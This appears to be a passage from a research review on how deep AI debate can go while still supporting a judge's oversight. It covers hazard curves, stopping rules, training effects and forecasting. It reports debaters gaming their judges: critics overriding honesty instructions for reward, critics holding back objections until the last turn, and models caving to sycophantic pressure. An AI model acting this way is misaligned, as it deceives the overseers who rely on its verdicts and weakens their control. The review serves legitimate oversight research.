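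*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) records two numbers for conversations in which a user keeps disagreeing with a model: the turn in which the model first abandons its position, and how many times it reverses. The second number separates a model that wavers once in turn two and then holds firm from one that also first wavers in turn two but keeps changing sides every turn. *FIGS* (2026) objects to both measures because the user in the debate part of the 2025 test never gives a reason to change. Any change of position therefore counts against the model, and the score can't distinguish firmness from stubbornness. Good reasons do come up in an exchange between models, so the event to count there should be a change from right to wrong, not any change of answer.

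Ignoring corrections can lead to very bad decisions about how many rounds to allow. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) had three copies of the same model answer multiple-choice questions and discuss them for three rounds. In 6,525 discussions between openly available models, 251 correct majorities turned into wrong ones. Always keeping the initial majority would have prevented all 251 errors, but it would also have lost 804 corrections and lowered accuracy by 8.5 points. An evaluator who looked only at failures would have concluded that these models could not sustain even one round, even though discussion improved their accuracy overall.

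Changes to the initial majority can also cause more failures than corrections. On a separate set of 1,255 discussions with many more failures, the researchers tested a rule that restored the initial majority whenever it changed in round one. The rule prevented 74 failures but also undid 56 corrections.

### The shape of the hazard

A hazard may stay constant, rise or fall from round to round, so a first-round result alone is not enough to estimate how many rounds an exchange can sustain. A constant hazard gives an exchange a half-life. At 5% per round, about half of all exchanges would have failed after 14 rounds. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes this model for single AI agents on long tasks, treating each task as a chain of steps that all have the same chance of ending the attempt.

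Li, Liu and Yuen recorded discussions that show a different pattern. The hazards below are calculated from the failure rates they reported and the round in which each failure began.

| Model | Correct majorities at the start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 1,016 | 4.2% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | about 1,094 | 6.1% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | about 979 | 3.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |

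For all three models, the hazard of failure was highest in the first exchange of answers. The table includes only failures that lasted until the end of round three. A majority that went wrong in round one had two rounds to recover and drop out of the count, so the true hazard of a first failure in round one was higher than the table shows. The slight rise for Phi-4-mini in round three may also be an artefact of this way of counting, since a majority that went wrong in the last round had no time to recover.

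#### Two studies of a single model under pressure

The two largest survival studies of language models in long exchanges both examine one model under pressure rather than two models debating. They are useful mainly for demonstrating the method and as evidence that no single hazard shape fits every model.

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) analysed 36,951 turns of conversation with nine models. Each conversation began with a question the model had answered correctly, followed by up to eight scripted challenges. Some asked "Are you sure?", while others insulted the model, appealed to expertise or suggested a specific wrong answer. The survival analysis counted the first wrong answer as the event and treated conversations that stayed right for all eight turns as censored.

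The hazard of failure rose sharply when a challenge differed a lot in meaning from the previous one. But the challenges came from a fixed list, so a large difference may partly indicate which message the model had just received. Conversations in which the messages had covered more ground in total were less likely to fail. Li and colleagues (2025) interpret this as adaptation, but the total grows with every turn and only conversations that have not failed keep adding to it, so survival itself may explain at least part of the association.

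They also built a warning system that estimates the chance of failure within the next two turns. In 140 test conversations, it raised an alarm before the failure in 76% of the 88 that failed, and raised a false alarm in 19% of the 52 that didn't. An evaluator could use a similar system to choose which debates to read closely, but would have to refit it on debates.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapts the marshmallow test, in which children can have one marshmallow now or two if they wait. At each of 20 steps, a model could wait for a larger reward or take a small one, which ended the run and counted as a failure. Across 84,540 runs with eight models, about one in six failed.

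The hazard followed three patterns, depending on the model. It was nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 failed mostly at the start. For Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small, the hazard peaked twice, the second time late in the run. Across all models, 6.2% of runs failed at the first step. If that hazard had stayed constant, only 28% of runs would have lasted all 20 steps, but 82% did. Projecting from the first round's hazard would therefore have been far too pessimistic here, although it was too optimistic in the worked example.

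In half of the conditions, the models could see other models' choices, which made no detectable difference to the hazard. But they saw no arguments, and the task had no right answer to defend, so the result gives little reason to expect that models in a debate would be equally unaffected by each other. Instructions had a much larger effect. The odds of failing at a given step were 8.7 times as high for models told to act as a child as for those told to act as an adult.

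#### A falling hazard may be an illusion

The hazard can fall from round to round even if no exchange becomes safer as it continues. Suppose 100 hard questions have a 30% hazard in every round and 100 easy ones have a 2% hazard. The overall hazard is 16% in round one, 13.7% in round two and 11.5% in round three, because the hard questions tend to fail sooner and the easy ones make up a growing share of those left. This could explain the early failures in both the discussions and the marshmallow runs.

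Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a survival curve with one run per task cannot show whether the hazard changes within a run, and that repeated runs can help. If each question has its own constant hazard, two runs on a question are exactly as likely to both last three rounds as one run is to last six. In the example with hard and easy questions, both probabilities are 50%. The evaluator therefore runs each question twice and compares the share of questions on which both runs last three rounds with the share of single runs that last six. The hazard tends to rise within an exchange if the first share is clearly higher, and to fall if it is clearly lower.

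The test needs independent runs. Two runs of a model with little randomness in its sampling will mostly succeed or fail together, which looks like a rising hazard. Zhao applied a version of the test to data on AI agents from the evaluation group METR. In one release of the data, the results pointed to a rising hazard for five leading models, the opposite of what others had concluded from the survival curves. The evidence depends on assumptions that can't be checked with those data, including that a long task behaves like a short one that lasts longer. Evaluators of debate are better placed because they can observe the same question at every depth.

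### Rules for stopping

Sustainable depth is one number for a whole set of exchanges, while a stopping rule can let each exchange, or each set of questions, end at a different point. The simplest rule ends an exchange when all the models agree, and more elaborate rules end it when the models' answers have stabilized.

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, had seven copies of a model, which they called judges, assess answers and discuss their assessments as peers for up to ten rounds. After each round, the researchers counted how many of the seven were right on each question and fitted a curve to the distribution of these counts. They then computed the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic*, which is the largest gap between the cumulative curves of two consecutive rounds. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they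 don't overlap. The discussion stopped once the statistic had stayed below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

The rule stopped discussions after two to eight rounds, and accuracy was never much more than one point below the result after all ten rounds. It works well for saving computation, but it has two limits as a measure of how many rounds an exchange can sustain.

The estimate requires the right answers, because the fitted curve describes how many participants are right. An evaluator can use it to choose how many rounds to run on a labelled set of questions, but not to decide when to end a discussion of a new question.

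More importantly, it detects that the results have stopped changing, but they can stop changing and still be wrong. Hu and colleagues found that by round two, most groups were either all right or all wrong. If all seven participants are right on 60 questions and wrong on the other 40 in every round, the statistic is zero and accuracy is 60%. The statistic would also be zero if ten questions went from all right to all wrong while ten others went the opposite way.

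In their own results on BIG-Bench, a collection of reasoning tasks, a vote among seven copies of Llama-3.1-8B without discussion was right 81.8% of the time. With discussion, the rule ended the exchange after seven rounds, when accuracy was 73.7%, and ten rounds gave 74.0%. The answers had become stable, but accuracy was about eight points below the initial vote. Seven rounds would have failed a sustainable-depth test that used the initial vote as its reference and a tolerance of, say, three points.

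*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) has the same weakness. It borrows a method for ending clinical trials early and applies it to a model's ratings of how much the participants agree, so a confident shared mistake would also end the discussion.

A stopping rule based on correctness needs data from past discussions with known answers. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) compares the current state of a discussion with similar states in earlier ones. Its rule stops the discussion when the lower confidence bound on the probability of a correct answer is high enough.

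Wang and colleagues use questions with known answers to decide which cases a person should check. Their system averages the probabilities that three different models give each possible answer, and shortlists the answers whose average is above a cutoff. The cutoff is set on the questions with known answers so that the shortlist includes the right answer at least 95% of the time. If the shortlist has only one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, it passes the shortlist to a person. After the last round, this would have sent 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers to a person, whereas stopping at agreement would have acted on all of them. Simple thresholds on the averaged probabilities caught about as many.

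The 95% guarantee holds for a round chosen in advance, but not if the system checks after every round and stops as soon as only one answer remains, because each check is another chance for a wrong answer to be the only one left. The same problem affects any evaluator who watches the results and ends the experiment at a favourable round.

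## Measuring depth when debaters are optimized to win

Most accuracy curves so far come from models that experimenters only instructed to debate. Developers who train with debate would also reward the models for winning, and the models would then learn new ways to use each turn. A curve measured before training may therefore not hold for the same format afterwards. For instance, rebuttals hardly changed the verdicts on untrained debaters, but *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) leaves open how optimization would change debate.

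### How training changes the debaters and the judge

Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained one model, of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play both proposer and critic on competition maths problems. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and warned that misleading the judge would be a failure. Under this prompt, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so late in training. By then, it behaved the same way under another prompt that told it to make the strongest case against the solution. The reward had overridden the instructions, so an evaluator who had counted concessions before training would have learned little about later debates.

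The judge's behaviour changed too, although the researchers never updated the judge. In a comparison run without a critic, its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial as the proposer learned to write solutions the judge accepted.

A judge's error rate can rise as debaters are trained, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose a judge catches every flaw in an argument except one kind of gap. If 20% of wrong solutions have that gap, the judge accepts 20% of wrong solutions. If training raises the share to 80%, it accepts 80%. This is judge hacking, and it needs no intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever earned votes. Each additional turn gives a debater another chance to exploit such a weakness and the opponent another chance to expose it, and only an experiment can show which effect is larger.

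### Depth and optimization as a grid

The evaluator has to vary debate length and optimization strength together. Each cell in this invented example gives the judge's accuracy.

| | No training | Some training | Heavy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 74% | 76% | 71% |
| 3 rounds | 76% | 78% | 77% |
| 6 rounds | 76% | 75% | 62% |

With a floor of 70%, and ignoring margins of error, untrained debaters can sustain at least six rounds and heavily trained debaters between three and five. Debate length and training need to be measured together, because the first column alone would suggest that long debates are harmless, and the top row alone would suggest that heavy training lowers the score by only a few points.

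Training steps are a poor scale for the columns because a step does not have the same effect at every depth. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate than for the run without a critic, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Comparing each depth at its peak and at the end of training is better.

The proposer's win rate against its current critic is also a poor measure, since it can stay the same while both improve. Kenton and colleagues instead matched saved versions of each player against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. The proposer kept improving for about the first 40% of training, and the critic for about the first 25%.

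#### Selection instead of training

Best-of-N selection avoids training altogether. The model writes many candidates, and the evaluator calculates which one would win if the judge's score decided. If *N* candidates have ranks from 1 (worst) to *N* (best), the chance that the one with rank *r* is the best of *n* random draws is

(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*

With one draw from a pool of 50 candidates, each has a 2% chance of being selected. With ten draws, if the best is kept, the top candidate has an 18% chance and the one ranked 25th has a 0.03% chance. A single pool can therefore give results for every strength of optimization.

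Arcadia Alignment extended this to debate by working backwards from the last turn. Suppose there are two solutions and two critiques of each, and the judge gives these probabilities that the solution is right:

| | After critique 1 | After critique 2 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right solution | 60% | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| Wrong solution | 90% | 30% | 60% | 30% |

The wrong solution scores higher than the right one, 60% to 55%, when the critic picks a critique at random, but the right solution scores higher, 50% to 30%, when the critic always picks the more damaging critique. The evaluator can set the strength of the proposer and the critic separately to see which of them is responsible for a change.

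Sampling quickly becomes expensive as depth increases. Arcadia Alignment sampled 50 solutions per question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took about 52,500 model calls. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater, this cost about $500 per question, or roughly $14,000 for the 28 questions in the main experiment. Adding a second critique, with 20 candidates for each rebuttal, would multiply the number of calls by about 20 and raise the cost to about $10,000 per question. By comparison, Wells and colleagues, who trained a much smaller model, estimated a cost of about $250 for a run of 100 training steps.

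Best-of-N selection also treats each question separately, so it cannot reveal a trick that a model learns on one problem and applies to all the others. This probably matters, because when Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, the skill of convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than the skill of solving them. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. Best-of-N may therefore underestimate judge hacking, especially in formats whose extra turns leave room for a standard trick.

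### What the first critique adds

In the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge read either the solution alone or the solution with a critique. A third run replaced the judge with the correct answers to give an approximate ceiling. The table shows the proposer's best accuracy on problems held back from training.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
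| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap to the ceiling, but the gain was a modest two points. Its effect after accuracy peaked matters more. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak. A developer who has no correct answers to check against can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that holds its gains is more useful than the two-point difference suggests.

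The statistics support the direction of this result better than its precision. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also pooled four debate runs with different word limits and prompts and compared them with three runs without a critic.

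The gain also depended on the critic's word limit. In their summary of the work, Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs without the limit, so the result is about debate with short critiques.

Selection had similar results on some tasks. Arcadia Alignment used programming problems, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and theorem proving in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critique reversed the drop in accuracy. On the puzzles, selection without a critic raised accuracy by about 20 points, so there was no judge hacking for the critic to correct.

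#### Argument or averaging

An opponent might help because the judge learns from its arguments, or only because it makes the judge's errors harder to exploit. A 2026 experiment separated these explanations by rebuilding the image game from Irving and colleagues' original paper. The judge is a small neural network that classifies a picture from 4 of its 36 squares. In consultancy, one agent names what the picture shows and chooses all four squares. In debate, an opponent chooses two of them to make the judge doubt the answer. The researchers varied each player's strength by having it choose at random from its top-ranked moves, ranging from all possible moves for the weakest player to only the best move for the strongest.

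On handwritten digits altered to remove simple statistical cues, a lone agent's answers were 94.7% correct when it chose squares at random and 72.0% correct when it was optimized at full strength. With an equally strong opponent, the agent's answers were about 93% correct. Across six sets of pictures, stronger optimization lowered the lone agent's accuracy by 3 to 23 percentage points, while accuracy in debate ended between 4 points below where it started and 2 points above.

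But the judge did nearly as well with no players. Averaging its opinions over all possible choices of squares came within three points of the best debate result on every set. The opponent mainly kept the first agent from making rare choices that fooled the judge, and did little to help the judge settle questions it could not have settled by averaging.

Arcadia Alignment's results have a similar explanation. A follow-up analysis posted with the study found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, and that choosing the most damaging critiques added almost nothing, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. The averaging also makes it harder to compare depths. The judge scored each solution once when it stood alone, 50 times with critiques and 1,000 times with rebuttals, so the longer formats benefited from more averaging as well as more argument. Sampling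 one critique and one rebuttal per solution would remove that advantage but make the scores noisier.

### Whether the critic needs optimizing

Arcadia Alignment found no reliable difference between an ordinary critic and one that picked the best of ten critiques. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that the proposer and critic have to learn together, because in preliminary runs a critic that didn't learn did no better than having no critic.

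Both results may be right, because a proposer can learn over many training steps which errors a fixed critic tends to miss, but it learns nothing from selection. Arcadia Alignment's questions may also have been too easy, since an ordinary critique and rebuttal already brought the proposer close to its maximum accuracy on two of the three tasks. Neither result is strong enough to justify leaving the critic untrained in a study of depth.

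The average also hides large differences between questions. A stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, usually by finding a case where the program failed. One of these problems asked how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network from its centre. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single example, and it gives 6 for the simplest star with two arms. A weak critique also got 6, and the judge thought the solution was 59% likely to be right. A stronger critique got 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

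Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, but the correct answer is 5. The first step reaches one end, and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average. The critic was right to reject the formula, but its calculation was wrong and the judge didn't notice. Selection had rewarded critiques for giving a definite number, correct or not. The same kind of critique could just as easily lead the judge to reject a correct solution.

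Even a critic that can identify correct solutions may struggle to convince a judge. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge rarely changed its initial verdict. Further rounds would help only if the judge can still change its verdict.

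### What a rebuttal adds

With their standard judge, Kenton and colleagues found no advantage in letting the proposer rebut the critique. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible answer to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. After that change, both its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones and the proposer's accuracy held up best with a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone and worst with neither. With the rebuttal, the proposer was nearly as accurate as it had been under the standard judge with a critique.

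This suggests that a judge benefits from longer exchanges when it cannot check the answer alone. In that case, the flat curves of capable judges on easy problems would be weak evidence about the hard problems debate is meant for. But this evidence comes from one weakened judge on one kind of task, and that judge's verdicts still got worse during training. They declined at about the same rate as the standard judge's verdicts with a critique, but from a lower starting point.

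Arcadia Alignment found that a rebuttal raised accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs, where the proposer won more often even though it was right less often. A plausible reason is that the judge could follow a program through a small input, or compare squares in a puzzle, but could not run a Lean proof, so a confident claim that a step would pass the checker was hard to dispute. If so, a rebuttal helps when it points to something the judge can verify, as the theory of debate predicts.

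More computation might explain the gains, so Arcadia Alignment also gave a lone proposer as many private reasoning tokens as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but the extra reasoning did better on the Lean proofs. The general pattern also held on 30 questions chosen at random from those the proposer got right only sometimes.

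These debaters had no private reasoning, which may have distorted the results. Critics often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them one by one before finding a real error, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them. If critics could discard their false starts in private, the rebuttal might have less to correct.

#### One turn or two, two turns or four

An older study by Arnesen and colleagues found no benefit from a second turn, even after training. They trained Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, to debate QuALITY questions. This raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while similar training for consultancy did not. But the judge was just as accurate when separate models were trained for debates with one turn per side as it was after two turns.

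A one-turn debate looks the same to the judge as a one-turn double consultancy, but in the second half of training, the judge generally reached more accurate verdicts with models trained as debaters than with models trained as consultants. Training against an opponent had changed what the models learned to write. In the two-turn version, fully trained debaters' speeches contained almost twice as many quoted words as before. The consultants quoted less, and 98% of the material quoted in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. An opponent can therefore improve a model's opening argument even if the judge ignores the rebuttals.

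In the image experiment, four turns usually produced worse results than two when the researchers trained the judge along with the game. On ordinary handwritten digits, the first player's answers were 93.4% correct with two turns and 88.9% with four. The judge saw four squares in both cases, so the amount of evidence can't explain the difference.

The researchers had no clear explanation, but their search budget may be the reason. With two turns, each player considered 36 candidate moves per turn. With four turns, each considered only six, so both versions examined 1,296 sequences. When the players searched every possible move against an untrained judge, the two-turn and four-turn results were within 0.4 points of each other on all six sets. The judge's training also differed, so this comparison doesn't prove that the search budget was responsible. But anyone who divides a fixed budget among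 more turns should check whether the debaters play each turn less well.

### Who speaks last

Wells and colleagues compared a two-turn game, in which the critic spoke once, with a four-turn game of solution, critique, rebuttal and final critique. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was either the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B or another copy of Qwen. In the four-turn game, the critic learned to call the solution correct in its first critique and then condemn it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

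The judge began to reject many more correct solutions. The weak judge's accuracy dropped sharply after about 50 training steps. Qwen, which had been an almost perfect judge before training, was also vulnerable, but its wrongful rejections rose more slowly and by less.

The extra turns seem to have helped the judge in one study and harmed it in the other, but the studies also differ in who spoke last.

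| Study | Turns | Last speaker | Verdicts during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | 2 | Critic | Deteriorated |
| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | 3 | Proposer | Held up better |
| Wells and colleagues | 4 | Critic | Deteriorated sharply |

An advantage for the last speaker could explain this pattern at least as well as length could. The models, problems and speech limits also differed, and Wells and colleagues used a single random seed.

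Wells and colleagues suggest two remedies. The debaters could make their final statements simultaneously, or the critic could lose a large part of its reward whenever the proposer shows that an objection is spurious. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* contrasts the game with American policy debate and also objects that the critic can save its most valuable attack for the end. Competitive debates between people commonly prevent this by barring new arguments from the closing speeches. The same rule would be easy to state for models, but someone would have to decide which arguments are new.

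Strategies like this also make prefix judging unreliable. If an evaluator cut one of the four-turn debates after the first critique, the judge would see a critic endorsing the solution, even if the critic was about to condemn it. The shortened debate would seem far worse at catching errors than a real two-turn debate. The earlier remedy, telling debaters that the exchange may end at any point, is not enough once they have learned to follow rewards over instructions. The training debates have to end at random points, so that a critic loses reward by holding back an objection.

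Alternatively, the evaluator can train separate debaters for each debate length and test each set at every length. If debaters trained on two-turn debates help the judge in four-turn debates, but debaters trained on four-turn debates do not, the harm comes from what the models learned rather than from the longer transcript.

### Proposer accuracy or judge accuracy

In Wells and colleagues' experiment, the proposer's accuracy kept rising even as the judge rejected more and more of its correct solutions. This was possible because they compared each reward with the average for eight attempts at the same problem, so training depended on which attempts earned more than others, not on whether the judge was usually right.

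Suppose half of the attempts are right. At first, the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Later, it accepts only 10% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the verdicts | 80% | 54% |
| Average reward | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Right attempts, compared with the average | +0.30 | +0.04 |
| Wrong attempts, compared with the average | −0.30 | −0.04 |

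The late verdicts are almost useless for telling whether a solution is right. Training on them still pushes the proposer towards right answers, but much more weakly. Even if the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones overall, the proposer may not improve. If the judge accepts one unusual kind of wrong answer more often than right answers, training can move the proposer towards that kind, even though the judge rejects most other mistakes. An evaluator should therefore measure the proposer's accuracy directly instead of inferring it from the verdicts.

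Proposer accuracy is the right measure when debate serves only as a training method. In the plan Kenton and colleagues describe, the developer keeps the proposer's first answer in deployment and discards the critic and all later turns. Whether the critic argued fairly then hardly matters, as long as the proposer learned to answer well. The evaluator should choose the depth by the proposer's accuracy at the end of training, tested without an opponent on new problems, because choosing by peak accuracy would require knowing when to stop training.

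Judge accuracy is the right measure when someone will act on the verdict, for example to label answers or to catch a deployed model's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a developer could train models to debate, then sometimes run the full debate during use to look for undesirable behaviour. A critic that condemns every solution would be useless for this, even if it had greatly improved the proposer.

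Judge accuracy and proposer accuracy can differ widely. On the altered digits in the image experiment, the first player's answers in a two-turn debate at full strength were 93% correct, while the judge's own classifications were 73% correct. Measured by judge accuracy, the debate would be a poor way to classify pictures, but measured by proposer accuracy, it would be a good way to get answers from the player.

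On tasks without known answers, the developer can't measure the proposer's accuracy during training. Judge accuracy on a small labelled sample can serve as a warning, since it fell along with the proposer's accuracy in the run without a critic. It can also give a false alarm, as it would have for Wells and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues propose using a stronger model, kept out of training, as a substitute for correct answers. This model could check the proposer's answers at each depth, but the evaluator would first need to test it on answers written by trained debaters, because the debaters may exploit some weaknesses it shares with the judge.

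## Testing whether short exchanges predict long ones

A developer who wants to use debate for week-long research tasks will probably have tested it only on much shorter exchanges, because long ones are expensive and hard questions with known answers are scarce. An evaluator can check whether short tests predict long ones by using them to forecast the results of deeper rounds before running those rounds.

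### What to forecast

The most demanding forecast is of a specific accuracy level, for example that the judge will be right 74% of the time after round eight. A developer needs this to decide whether an eight-round exchange would stay above a fixed minimum accuracy. Deciding whether to run more rounds requires only a forecast of whether accuracy will be higher or lower than it was after round two. A developer choosing between two formats only needs to forecast which will be more accurate in the longer exchange.

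Short exchanges can correctly predict whether judges will be more accurate with debate or consultancy in long ones, even if they badly mispredict the accuracy of each. For example, the ranking would hold if both lost ten points as the exchanges got longer. But the ranking can also reverse. In the six-round experiment by Khan and colleagues, weaker judges became less accurate with more rounds of debate, while accuracy rose with more rounds of consultancy. If both trends continued, consultancy would eventually overtake debate.

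The ranking also depends on the judge. Jiang and colleagues compared debate with their collaborative format across judges of different strength. Collaboration beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judges but lost by 3.7% and 2.8% with stronger ones. A ranking measured in short exchanges with one judge is therefore a poor predictor of the ranking in long exchanges with another.

Arnesen and colleagues came closest to testing whether short exchanges predict longer ones, by training separate models for one-turn and two-turn exchanges. Debate gave the most accurate verdicts at both lengths. In one-turn exchanges, judges became more accurate as consultants became more skilled, but this didn't happen with two turns. A developer who had tested only one-turn exchanges would therefore have wrongly expected two-turn consultancy to improve along with the models.

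### Running the test

The evaluator

1. splits the questions at random into two sets,
2. runs rounds one to three on the first set and fits a curve to the results,
3. writes down a forecast for rounds six and twelve, with a margin of error, and
4. runs all twelve rounds on the second set and compares the results with the forecast.

The debaters need the same instructions about length in both sets.

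The evaluator should test the forecast on new questions because a curve fitted to one set also fits that set's random quirks. However, the new set may be harder. Suppose the forecast is 78% after round three and 74% after round eight, and the new questions give 75% and 71%. The forecast was three points too high in both rounds, but the forecast drop of four points was correct. The evaluator should report both the error in the level and the error in the change.

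Extending a trend also magnifies noise. Suppose accuracy after each round has a standard error of two points, which is about right for 400 questions and a judge who is right 80% of the time. The simplest forecast repeats the last step *m* more times:

forecast = (*m* + 1) × last round − *m* × round before it

If the errors in the two rounds are independent, the forecast has a standard error of 2 × √((*m* + 1)² + *m*²), which is 4.5 points for one round ahead and 15.6 points for five. Prefix judging reduces the standard error because errors in verdicts on the same debates tend to be positively correlated. If the errors in the two rounds have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error for five rounds ahead falls to 7.2 points, which is still too large for most purposes.

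A forecast should be more accurate than assuming that nothing changes after the last measured round, and it should be tested in more than one experiment. Someone who guesses the direction at random in ten experiments will be right in eight or more about 5% of the time, so eight successes are only weak evidence of skill. If accuracy fell in nine of the ten, always forecasting a fall would have done better. The ten experiments should therefore differ in their judges, debaters and tasks, and deeper rounds of the same debate don't count as separate experiments.

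### A series that peaks after round three

*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports results for every debate length from zero to five rounds, so the method can be tried after the fact. The task was to decide whether a model had given an unsafe answer to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past its safeguards. A critic pointed out safety violations in the answer, a defender replied, and a judge scored the risk. All three were copies of Qwen3-14B. The researchers compared the verdicts with human labels for 12,000 answers, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance.

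| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.735 | 0.726 | 0.722 |

Suppose an evaluator had stopped after round three. Here are four forecasts that they could have made from the first four results.

| Forecasting rule | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last step | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| Assume no change | 0.735 | 0.735 |
| Fit a curve that levels off | 0.732 | 0.732 |
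| Fit a parabola | 0.677 | 0.573 |
| **Actual result** | **0.726** | **0.722** |

The curve that levels off has the form *c* − *a* × *b*^*r*, where *r* is the number of rounds and *c* is the value it approaches. Its forecasts are the closest, with errors of 0.006 and 0.010. Fitted to these data, however, it only rises, so it cannot forecast a decline. Assuming no change is nearly as accurate, while repeating the last step gives an error of 0.055 at round five.

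Of the four forecasts, only the parabola predicts a decline, but its predicted values are by far the least accurate. It predicts that by round five the judge will perform only as well as it did without any debate. An evaluator who scored the forecasts by direction alone would still have ranked the parabola first.

#### How many debates reached round five

The published costs suggest that most of these debates ended early. The average cost per answer, in ten-thousandths of a dollar, was 1.15 without debate and 2.66, 3.33, 3.85, 4.03 and 4.31 when up to one, two, three, four and five rounds were allowed. Allowing a first round added 1.51, but allowing a fourth added only 0.18. A fourth round should cost at least as much as a first, since the models have more text to read. If so, at most about one debate in eight reached a fourth round.

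The figures for four and five rounds are therefore for debates allowed to run up to that length, and the kappa for all 12,000 answers is weak evidence about the debates that continued. Overall accuracy fell by roughly a third of a percentage point from round three to round four. If that loss came entirely from one debate in eight, accuracy in those debates fell by almost three percentage points.

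Ending some debates early also limits what the forecast covers. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) describes a system for detecting hate speech in which a prosecutor and a defender argue before a judge, but only about posts that an initial check doesn't settle. Removing this check and debating every post at length lowered accuracy from 79.95% to 74.47% on one dataset and from 73.49% to 72.23% on another. A curve fitted to debates that end early may therefore not apply when every question gets the full number of rounds. The best number of rounds was three on the first dataset and two on the second, so the position of the peak also did not carry over from one dataset to the other.

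#### Whether the decline is real

Lin and colleagues attribute the fall in kappa after round three to noise and accumulated errors in overly long debates. But the fall between rounds three and five was only 0.013, and the published figures have no margins of error.

About a quarter of the answers were unsafe. If the judge flagged roughly as many, a fall of 0.013 in kappa corresponds to a fall of half a percentage point in accuracy, or about 60 more wrong verdicts out of 12,000. The strength of this evidence for a decline depends on how many verdicts changed in total. If 180 became wrong and 120 became right, McNemar's formula gives *z* ≈ 3.5, which is strong evidence, but with 630 and 570, *z* is about 1.7 and the difference could reasonably be due to chance.

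Even the stronger result may be overstated, because the 12,000 answers come from only 100 harmful requests, each repeated 120 times with different attacks and target models. If changes in the verdicts on the same request have a correlation of just 0.05, the variance is about seven times as large as for independent answers, and *z* drops from 3.5 to 1.3. An evaluator with the raw data could check this by resampling whole requests.

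Round three had the highest score of the six rounds, so part of its lead is probably luck. The data support a large gain from the first round to the third and little change afterward. They don't establish a decline, and a forecast of no change would have been good enough for most decisions about this system.

### Why short debates failed with human judges and longer ones succeeded

The best-known evidence that short debates are a poor guide to long ones comes from experiments with people. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave judges one argument for each of two answers and found no benefit. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a counter-argument to each side and again found none. In 2023, Michael and colleagues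 let debates continue for as long as the judge wanted, and judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancy. These results don't establish that debate starts to work once it is long enough.

The two-turn study does properly compare depths. The same judges answered after the arguments and again after the counter-arguments. In a control condition, they saw only the quotations that accompanied the arguments and counter-arguments. Judges could also abstain, and in one version the scoring encouraged them to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure.

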